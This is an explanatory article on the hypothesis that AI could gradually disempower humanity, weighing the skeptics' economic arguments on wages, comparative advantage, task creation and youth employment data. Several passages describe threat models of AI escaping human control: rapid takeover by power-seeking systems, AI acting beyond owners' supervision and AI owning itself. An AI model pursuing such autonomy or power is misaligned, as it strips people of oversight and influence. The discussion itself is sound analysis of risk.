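# Arguments that gradual disempowerment by AI is unlikely or manageable

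## What gradual disempowerment claims and what a skeptic must deny

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could permanently lose influence over its economies, states and cultures as AI systems replace people step by step as workers, officials, artists and advisers. It holds that this could happen without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Proponents regard gradual disempowerment as a serious risk, while skeptics think it is unlikely or that societies can manage it.

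### The six claims

Most economies and governments give people a good deal of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues ask what keeps this so, and whether it would survive the arrival of machines that do most things better than people do. Their argument has six claims:

1. People live within large systems, such as markets and governments, which they influence and which shape their lives in turn. These systems broadly satisfy human preferences, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
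2. Two things keep the systems in line with what people want. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought in order to run at all.
3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively, and so make the outcomes worse.
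5. The systems affect one another, so that trouble in one can spread. A company's wealth can buy influence over the rules that govern it, and those rules can make it wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events. At the extreme they could no longer feed and protect themselves, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

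The list leaves open the large question of whether economies, states and cultures will come to depend less on people. The paper's case that they will rests on competition. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, an explainer from October 2026, illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer called Hammer Co. The chief executive likes the staff and does not want to dismiss them. Then a rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. Hammer Co. must buy the robots too or go out of business. Armies face the same pressure, since a side that waits for human decisions will be slower than one that doesn't.

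The economist Tyler Cowen also doubts the opening claim. In a response quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he asked when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz, a blogger and a proponent of the argument, grants that no single body was ever in charge. But he argues that human preferences, though weighted very unequally, have still shaped events more than anything else, because institutions that fail people badly enough eventually break down and people replace them.

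### Explicit and implicit alignment

"Alignment" usually means that an AI system does what its developer or user wants. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole societies, and distinguish two ways an economy or a state can stay aligned with its people. Under explicit alignment, people deliberately steer the system by voting, buying or striking. Under implicit alignment, the system serves people without being steered because it cannot run without them.

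The American economy shows both explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment comes from consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP) by the paper's figures, so firms that make things nobody wants lose most of their market. Implicit alignment comes from the need for labour, which accounts for about 60% of GDP. Because firms cannot produce without workers, employers and governments have a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, whether or not they care about them. (The two percentages overlap, because one measures how the economy's income is spent and the other how people earn it.) The two forms of alignment also depend on each other, since wages pay for much of what households buy, and a worker who loses her wage therefore loses some of her influence as a customer.

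A state has the same double tie to its citizens. The explicit tie is elections, and the implicit one is that a government needs taxpayers to fund it, soldiers to fight for it and officials to carry out its orders, all of whom can refuse. If taxes came from AI profits and machines did the fighting and the paperwork, rulers would have less reason to keep citizens on their side. Kulveit, speaking to CBS News, compared this to the position of oil states. Mowshowitz, also a proponent, thinks the link between taxation and representation matters less than the paper suggests. He thinks the strongest check is that people can rebel or stop turning up for work, and he notes that even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and able to produce.

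Culture's dependence on people is less obvious. Ideas have so far needed human minds to carry them, and a way of life that left its followers unable to work or survive tended to die out with them. The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is skeptical of the hypothesis as a whole but agrees that this particular limit on culture disappears once human labour has no economic value.

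Such dependence gives people leverage over an employer or a government, which is the ability to win concessions by withholding labour, money, votes or cooperation. The workers at Hammer Co. can stop production by walking out, but only until the robots arrive. Implicit alignment is broader than leverage because it works even when nobody threatens anything. For example, a government that needs engineers will build schools without waiting for a strike. According to Kulveit and colleagues, implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

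### Delegation

People give up their roles to AI by delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not a person still signs off on it. Human approval can hide how much has been delegated. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, has worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon on a model of how such handovers erode human agency. In a July 2026 interview, Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, he describes three mechanisms. Organizations may automate people out of a decision. AI systems may in effect join the group that decides. Or an AI system may have no vote but still choose which options people see, so that they never learn what it left out. Boudreaux calls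 this last mechanism agenda control and thinks it is the hardest to detect. He also thinks that each handover may be sensible on its own, but that thousands or millions of them can add up to a situation in which no human is deciding anything.

People can delegate decisions without being disempowered, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and the authority they have handed over. It reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A bank customer whose software picks her investments has delegated, but she is disempowered in this sense only if neither she nor anyone acting for her could take back control of those decisions.

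The hypothesis is also distinct from claims about what chatbots do to individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with AI assistants for what it calls situational disempowerment, in which a user may, for example, leave with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that are not authentically her own. It treats the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper as more permanent and more structural. It also predicts an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone.

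### How much people would lose, and how quickly

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways humans could lose influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but decide a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

Some invented figures show how one could turn into the other. Suppose that an economy grows twentyfold while people's total income doubles. People used to receive all of the income and now receive a tenth of it. They are richer than ever, yet nine tenths of what the economy produces goes to purposes they did not choose. That is relative disempowerment. Now suppose that AI-run firms bid for the same land and energy that people need, and the price of food and housing triples. The doubled income buys a third less food and housing than people had at the start, and if the trend continues they slide into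 absolute disempowerment in the middle of a boom. The paper's warning about extinction follows this route: human flourishing takes a lot of resources, and people without influence may not be able to hold on to them. (The example assumes that income can go somewhere other than to people, which many skeptics deny.)

Gradual disempowerment differs from the older picture of AI catastrophe, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, associates that picture with writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. A rapid takeover requires AI systems that seek power, but proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument say their scenario does not. According to Mowshowitz, the AI systems need not be misaligned, that is, pursue something other than what their developers or users want. They also need not misunderstand their instructions, revolt,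 or collude against people; Hammer Co.'s robots, for example, make hammers as ordered.

The two dangers are still connected. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 essay, Kulveit calls the risk of a rapid loss of control real and unacceptably high. He agrees that the gradual process matters most in worlds where the rapid one does not come first, and adds that the gradual process makes coups more likely. The gradual process could also happen quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, summarizing the paper, estimated it would take perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

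### Where a skeptic can object

For gradual disempowerment to be complete, AI must replace people in most of the roles on which economies, states and cultures depend. People must lose their influence as a result, and they must either fail to notice the loss or notice it and fail to undo it. A skeptic needs to rule out only one of these steps, but must rule it out permanently. Showing that people will keep their jobs for another twenty years doesn't show that they won't be disempowered later.

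The story of Hammer Co. illustrates each objection. A skeptic who doubts the replacement can ask whether robots would take every job in the firm, or whether some customers would pay extra for a handmade hammer. In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik recalls that he long held a similar view, that AI would execute while people imagined, and that judgment, taste and values would remain human matters. He found this view harder to hold once his chatbot began suggesting better ways to frame his questions.

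A second skeptic may accept that AI will replace the firm's workers but point out that its shareholders will still receive the profits. Davidson argues that people would stop earning wages but still own capital, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. He expects many people to lose power, but to other people. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked the paper's defenders to explain concretely how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, makes a similar objection based on political rights, arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Mowshowitz replies to the ownership objection that owners who insist on supervising their AI systems will lose to owners who let them act freely, so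 AI systems will increasingly act outside anyone's actual control, even if people still legally own the firms. He thinks the original paper should have stated this premise explicitly.

People may also see what is happening and step in. Davidson also argues that a danger that unfolds slowly gives people time to understand it, and that they could use AI to help them respond. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the conflict and political mobilization he would expect, which could slow, divert or reverse the transformation. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "Not necessarily", because problems in the economy, state and culture would make one another worse. Boudreaux also worries that there may be no dramatic moment to notice, since each step can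 feel like a convenience.

The skeptics' main arguments fall under these three objections as follows:

- *AI may not replace people.* Comparative advantage may keep human work worth paying for even where AI is better at everything; automation may keep creating new work; customers may want human-made goods and human company; AI may spread slowly, as a normal technology; and regulation may limit delegation in hospitals, courts, banks and armies.
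- *Replacement may not cost people their influence.* People may go on owning the capital; the law may deny AI systems legal personhood and require a human owner; and what looks like the disempowerment of humanity may really be power concentration, in which a few people hold nearly all the influence.
- *People may notice the loss and reverse it.* Institutions have adapted to new technologies before; the public may resist; and gradual change may leave time to correct mistakes.

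Among proponents, Kulveit, his co-authors and Mowshowitz have argued the case at greatest length. Davidson, Cowen and Jedlička are skeptics, each for different reasons. By autumn 2026, CBS News had brought the subject to a general audience, and Rodrik was telling newspaper readers, without using the term "gradual disempowerment", that people can still choose what place to give AI.

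## Comparative advantage and human wages

Some economists expect people to keep working for good pay even if AI becomes better than humans at every job. They base this on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than other producers would. This can be true even of a producer who is worse at making everything. The textbook example is a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs one, because typing would take time away from his deals.

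### Smith's argument

The economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, put AI in the place of the venture capitalist. He grants at the outset that AI may one day do everything better than people. His argument then runs as follows:

1. AI needs compute, meaning computing hardware and the time to run on it. At any moment the world has a limited amount of compute, and human work uses none.
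2. Compute that goes to one job is not available for another. The real cost of using AI for a job is therefore the most valuable thing the same compute could have done instead, which economists call its opportunity cost.
3. AI will go to the jobs where it adds the most value, and people will do the rest.
4. A world with so much productive AI would be extremely rich, and rich customers would pay well for whatever people still did.

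Smith illustrates the second and third steps with a doctor. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it on the patient wastes $1,000. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at medicine. As for pay, Smith imagines an economy that produces $10 million per person each year, where well-off people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

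Many readers thought Smith was promising that people would always have good jobs. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he explains that he meant only that they might, if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith notes that markets have done similar things before, as with the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

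He thinks most governments would step in before people starved, and he now favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He also lists dangers that would remain even if wages did not fall. The owners of AI could become far richer than everyone else. The jobs that suit people could change faster than people can retrain. AI systems might also one day own themselves, and then their profits would no longer go to humans.

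### The price of an hour of AI

Suppose that in one hour an AI can make 1,000 units of good A or 100 units of good B, while a person can make 10 of A or 5 of B. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes. The person gives up only 2, so she has the comparative advantage in B. But nobody will pay her more for a unit of B than an AI would charge to make it, so the price of AI sets a ceiling on her wage.

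| | If an AI-hour costs $10,000 | If an AI-hour costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one unit of A made by AI | $10 | 0.1 cents |
| Cost of one unit of B made by AI | $100 | 1 cent |
| Most a person can earn per hour making A | $100 | 1 cent |
| Most a person can earn per hour making B | $500 | 5 cents |

The theorem of comparative advantage holds in both columns, so total output is higher if the person makes B. But she earns up to $500 an hour in one case and 5 cents in the other, and the theorem does not determine which case she will face.

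Her 5 cents an hour still buys five units of B or fifty of A, exactly as $500 did before, because their prices have fallen too. But she can now buy far less of anything that has not become cheaper. If her food and rent cost $40 a day, she could once earn that in under five minutes. At 5 cents an hour, she would need a hundred eight-hour days. So cheap AI does her no harm if it can make everything she needs, but it can ruin her if she also needs things AI cannot make more of, such as land. This is why Smith's caveat about energy and land matters so much to his argument.

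Smith's critics often reply that compute will become so cheap that comparative advantage stops mattering. He answers that abundant AI would make society richer, that a richer society would want more AI, and that the opportunity cost of AI would therefore keep rising. He is right that abundance cannot refute the theorem. But the theorem does not establish that each hour of AI becomes more valuable as the supply grows, which depends on how the economy works.

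Evidence on AI prices is mixed. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of research from autumn 2026, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023 on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. If the cost of having AI do someone's job fell at the same rate, a wage ceiling of $500 an hour would drop to about $38 after one year and $3 after two. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that costs fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year, and noted that much of the progress on these tests has come from models that cost more to run.

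The most capable AI may stay scarce for some time, as Smith's argument requires. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million advanced AI agents at once. But the same chips could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models. The scarcity of the best models does little to protect a worker whose job one of these efficient models can do, because replacing her would take little compute.

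### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) worked out what would happen to wages if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the supply of compute grew without limit. By AGI, he means the know-how to do any kind of work with some finite amount of compute.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, growing food and doing science. People also value supplementary work, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests examples such as crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics.

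In the model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't require both sides to specialize. Restrepo's slides for *We Won't Be Missed* use the classic example of bread and wine to explain why. Suppose that AI makes all the bread and people make all the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread grows but the supply of wine doesn't, so eventually it makes sense to use some of the compute to make wine. When one trading partner is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine what the smaller partner can charge.

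Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, human labour is worth the compute it saves. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output follows a simple formula:

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is all human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and *A* is the output of one unit of compute. A worker's wage is *A* times the compute needed to replace her. This wage is above zero because compute always has other uses, as Smith says. People in supplementary jobs that AI has not taken over earn less than that, because otherwise automating those jobs would be profitable. They may keep their jobs indefinitely, but their wages don't rise as the economy grows.

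The labour share is the part of national income that people earn by working. In this model it equals *H* divided by *Q* + *H*. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute and the economy also has 100 units of actual compute. Labour then receives 100 out of 200, or 50%. If compute grows to 9,900 units, labour receives 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Output has grown fiftyfold and no one's wage has fallen. As compute keeps growing, the labour share approaches zero.

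Wages and the labour share can move in opposite directions in real economies too. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that more automation would lower it further while raising average wages. Maxwell Tabarrok disputes the decline. In *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025), he argues that the labour share has stayed between 50% and 60% for two centuries, and that recent figures miss benefits such as employer healthcare. Either way, a labour share of 1% would be far below any on record.

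Restrepo also argues that the average wage would be higher than it was before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. If that were more than they add to the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive market already arranges work so that no such move can raise output. The workers must therefore add at least as much in the AGI economy as they did before it, and their pay matches what they add.

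This result concerns only the average wage, so some workers may lose a great deal. It compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, and it assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If land or energy is also scarce, workers in the AGI-free zone have to compete for it with the AI economy, and the proof fails. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and land income would still rise. A rise in that total would benefit landowners more than renters.

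The model also bears on Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of AI will keep climbing. In the basic version, when compute limits automation, the value of a unit of compute falls as compute accumulates and then levels off, so wages level off too. In Restrepo's second version, AI can do scientific research, which makes every unit of compute more productive. His formula then implies that wages rise with technology, as Smith hopes, but output rises faster and the labour share goes to zero, as in the basic version.

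### What Restrepo's discussants dispute

In *Discussion*, their formal response to the chapter, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that the economy would grow in step with compute and labour alone, because materials such as rare earths may run short whatever AI can do. They also doubt that people would keep wanting the same mix of things as they became richer, since rising incomes have tended to shift spending towards healthcare, education and entertainment.

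The discussants consider the gains to workers much less certain than Restrepo does. He compares full automation with an economy that has none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from partial to full automation could leave workers worse off. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Restrepo's model also assumes that workers receive the value of what they produce, but the discussants worry that workers may not get even that if the owners of AI become rich enough to dominate politics.

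Thompson and his colleagues also object that compute may not keep growing as Restrepo assumes, which favours the skeptics. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and chip components are approaching the size of atoms. Better algorithms can make up for slow hardware, but they too have limits. Thompson and his colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision tasks that AI can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI's thirteenfold fall is much steeper, at about 92% a year, but it is based on test performance and excludes the cost of installing a system in a workplace.

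The discussants also point out that growth may not require AI that can do everything. They can't see how compute could replace athletes, for instance, since people watch sport to see humans struggle and win. But if AI can do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit, most of Restrepo's conclusions still hold. Finding a job that only people can do therefore doesn't show that the economy depends on it.

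### Newman, Dillon and the horses

The software entrepreneur and blogger Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024), objects that Smith leaves out much of what makes a worker worth hiring. An AI may need less time to do a job than a customer would need to explain it to a person. Most jobs also use up something valuable besides the worker's time. Suppose a carpenter turns $60 of timber into a chair that sells for $50, while a robot turns the same timber into a table that sells for $100. Hiring the carpenter would lose $10 even if the carpenter worked for free. In the earlier example, some wage, however small, was always worth paying because the person making B used no materials.

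Newman then asked Smith by email why someone who cared only about increasing wealth would use land, energy and materials to keep people alive rather than to build more chip factories. He published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Smith had argued that chip factories are a bottleneck because the cost of building one doubles about every four years. Newman replied that the world could keep building older kinds of factory, and Smith agreed. Smith didn't claim to know whether compute would stay scarce in the long run, which he said depends on technology. He said that limiting the energy supply to data centres would protect human jobs if natural limits did not.

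Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most points. Both think people should have plenty of work if something limits the production of AI, whether the limit is natural or legal. Without such a limit, governments could still share out the wealth, for instance by nationalizing natural resources and paying the proceeds to citizens. If none of this happens, and AI can replace every human skill, many people could become destitute. Newman does not expect a natural limit to hold, so on his view the outcome depends on what governments choose to do. He had already complained that Smith's argument shifts from economics to politics.

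Charles Dillon, another critic, writes in a passage quoted in the discussion of Tabarrok's article that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". The market does not guarantee a living wage even now. By his figures, about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and 78% cannot afford a healthy diet. Dillon also points to horses, which had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived and lost their jobs anyway. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

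Smith takes the comparison between humans and horses seriously. He thinks horses lost out because they competed with more profitable uses of city stable space and of their keepers' time. Humans could similarly lose out to more profitable uses of energy.

Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) gives the fullest reply on the skeptics' side. He argues that engines were better than horses by about the same margin at everything horses did, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others, which leaves people room to specialize. He adds that people can use new tools, as farmers did when they moved from ploughs to tractors, while horses could not. People also own the AI systems, so they will receive the profits and spend some of them on one another's work. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, likewise thinks the comparison with horses holds only if AI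 becomes a perfect substitute for human labour.

But uneven ability alone does not protect wages. In the earlier example, the AI was a hundred times better than the person at making A and only twenty times better at making B, yet she could still end up earning 5 cents an hour. Tabarrok accepts that people could produce more and earn less if prices fell fast enough. His point about tools is stronger, since technology has raised wages for two centuries, but it is weaker when applied to an AI that can drive the tractor better than a person can.

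Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, models how scarce land could affect wages. Output in his model depends on labour, capital and land, and AI counts as extra labour. If land accounts for a tenth of output, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays fixed, wages fall by half. A doubling of productivity would cancel the loss, so wages could hold up for a long time while technology improves quickly. Barnett is pessimistic because he believes technology must eventually approach physical limits while the number of AI workers continues to grow. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He doesn't conclude that people would starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

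### An income is not leverage

If Smith is right and everyone keeps a well-paid job, people would avoid absolute disempowerment, at least while they could afford food and housing, but they could still lose all influence. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay by a researcher who studies gradual disempowerment, accepts much of the case from comparative advantage but asks what bargaining power workers will have and who will own the AI, questions that high wages would not settle.

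Smith and Newman agree on limiting data centres or sharing out the wealth, but either remedy would have to overcome opposition from people who own nearly everything the economy runs on. Voters may be able to force these changes, and they may own some of the capital themselves. But the threat to stop working, which has helped people win such fights in the past, would have little effect.

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage equals the cost of the compute that could replace her. If she and her colleagues strike for a 10% rise, their employer can save money by buying the compute instead. A general strike would also give workers little leverage if labour's share of income were small. It would cut output by half if that share were 50% but by only 1% if it were 1%, even though wages could be the same in both cases. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse.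 If half the workers stopped in the economy with 9,900 units of compute, output would fall by 0.5%.

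## Whether automation keeps creating work for people

Besides comparative advantage, which concerns who does existing work, skeptics argue that technology keeps adding new kinds of work. Restrepo and the economist Daron Acemoglu developed the standard account of how this happens. They treat the economy as a long list of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. They call it displacement when automation moves tasks from people to machines, and reinstatement when technology creates new tasks at which people have the advantage. In this account, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) summarize it in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, long-run employment depends on the balance between the two.

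If every task earns an equal slice of national income, the labour share follows a simple formula:

labour share = tasks that people do ÷ all tasks

Suppose there are 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60%. If machines take over 10 of these, it falls to 50%. If 25 new tasks then appear and people do them all, people do 75 of 125 tasks and the share returns to 60%. It takes 25 new tasks to make up for 10 lost ones because each new task also adds to the total.

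Skeptics argue that people have always found enough new tasks when earlier technologies automated work, and that AI is another technology of the same kind.

### New job titles since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence about the past. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and census staff classify the answers with an index of about 30,000 occupational titles, adding new titles as they appear in the answers. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and counted each added title as new work. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. New titles can lag well behind new work. The Wright brothers told the 1910 census that they were aeroplane inventors, but "Airplane Designer" did not enter the index until 1950.

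Esposito and Zhang report an estimate, made by this method, that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in specialties that had appeared since 1940. Among professionals, the share was 74%. The 60% includes people whose work existed in some form in 1940, because many of the new titles describe a new specialty in an old trade, like the solar electrician, or a small trade that grew, like nail care.

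Autor and colleagues also studied where new work comes from by comparing the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces, as with a 1999 method for strengthening fingernails. They classed it as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers carry out, as with a 1976 machine for processing mail. New job titles appeared where augmentation patents were common. Automation patents brought no new titles and reduced employment in the occupations they affected. The results held when the researchers used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to isolate cause and effect.

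So the new work came from other inventions, not from automation itself, and those inventions happened to arrive in many of the occupations that were being automated. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has cut demand for labour more sharply in the past four decades, while augmentation has not raised it any faster. They consider their measures too rough to settle the matter.

New work has also grown slowly. According to Esposito and Zhang, job titles added between 2000 and 2018 made up only 9.9% of American work in 2018. Estimates for single decades vary a lot with the method. Titles added in the 1990s made up 11.4% of work in 2000 in Autor's data, but 4.4% in an earlier study by the economist Jeffrey Lin. Both figures are far below what rapid automation would require. If machines took over 30 of the 60 tasks that people do in the example, people would need 75 new tasks to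 restore the labour share, and those new tasks would make up 71% of their work.

Esposito and Zhang offer skeptics some reassurance about the timing of job losses. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, existing American firms cut almost a million more jobs a year than they added, while new firms added 2.78 million. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 employed 42% of workers. Job losses may therefore show up before the jobs that replace them. In their model of AI, a sudden improvement cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, but the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent, and they later recover.

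The model also has people checking the AI's work and maintaining every new product. It therefore assumes that new activity will need human workers, which is the point proponents dispute.

### Who would do the new tasks

New tasks have helped workers only because people could do them better or more cheaply than machines. A mail sorter replaced by a machine could retrain as a nail technician, something the machine could not do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue that people stayed employed through earlier waves of technology because human ability is general. An AI system that was just as general would take away this advantage. If machines also do the 25 new tasks in the first example, people are left with 50 tasks out of 125. The labour share falls to 40%, which is lower than if the new tasks had never appeared.

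In his slides for JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek argues that labour was the scarce resource that limited production in the industrial age, because firms could build more machines but not more workers. In the age of AI, he argues, they can reproduce labour too. He proposes using some of the extra output to compensate workers.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out when people would run out of tasks. They divide work into tasks and assume that technology automates ever more complex ones. If complexity has no upper limit, and enough tasks are very complex, there may always be work left for people and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, AI may eventually reach it, and wages would then collapse.

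It would be hard to tell in advance whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can get. Suppose the most complex task AI can handle has a complexity of 1 today, and this maximum doubles every year. If there is no limit, suppose the share of tasks AI can't do is 1 divided by that maximum. If there is a limit, suppose the complexity of tasks is spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| Year | AI's reach | Tasks left for people, no limit | Tasks left for people, limit of 100 |
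|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 96% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 84% |
| 6 | 64 | 2% | 36% |
| 7 | 128 | 1% | 0% |

After four years, the world with a limit looks much safer for workers, who still do 84% of tasks there, but three years later they do none. Healthy employment today is therefore compatible with either world.

Wages can also fall before AI can do everything. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers wages, while additional capital makes the remaining workers more productive, which raises wages. If automation gets too far ahead, wages fall even though plenty of tasks remain. AI that speeds up innovation could raise the returns to both labour and capital, but shortages of resources in fixed supply could deepen the fall in wages.

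In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave a chance of more than 10% to each of three scenarios: business as usual (the skeptics' scenario), AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. Restrepo is more optimistic about average wages after AGI, but the labour share also tends to zero in his model. Skeptics who argue that new tasks will preserve people's leverage therefore have to identify tasks that a general AI could not take over. Jobs that exist because buyers want a person to do them are one candidate.

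### Young workers since 2022

The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs is the August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They follow monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers and sort occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

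Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them, while dismissals and resignations did not increase. A firm that stops recruiting juniors is unlikely to face a strike over it, since none of its workers has lost a job. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's AI model Claude to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use it to help them work, employment was flat or rising. This fits the difference Autor and colleagues found between automation and augmentation.

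Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Among young workers, the most exposed occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed, but adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but only about 2 points in a national survey, and the 2-point gap could be chance.

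Remote work may explain some of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that remote work makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms prefer experienced staff. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones exposed to AI, so a study that measures only AI exposure may pick up the effect of remote work. When analysed separately, high exposure to remote work and high exposure to AI each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the analysis, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often undetectable.

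The timing of the fall in junior hiring supports those who attribute it to remote work. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level in all four countries when ChatGPT came out. The share is now 8 to 11 points below that level, according to Fortune (2026), so about half of the drop came before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed also linked unemployment among young graduates to remote work and not to AI, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a similar result for pay by the economist Joshua Mask.

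Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for remote work reduces their estimate only from 18 points to 15, and that young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to their own data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

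If Lambert and Schindler are right, AI has displaced fewer young workers than many people think. But their results concern the hiring of juniors relative to seniors up to 2025, and they say AI could still strongly affect the labour market. Neither side has tested whether people would get new tasks when competing with a much more capable AI.

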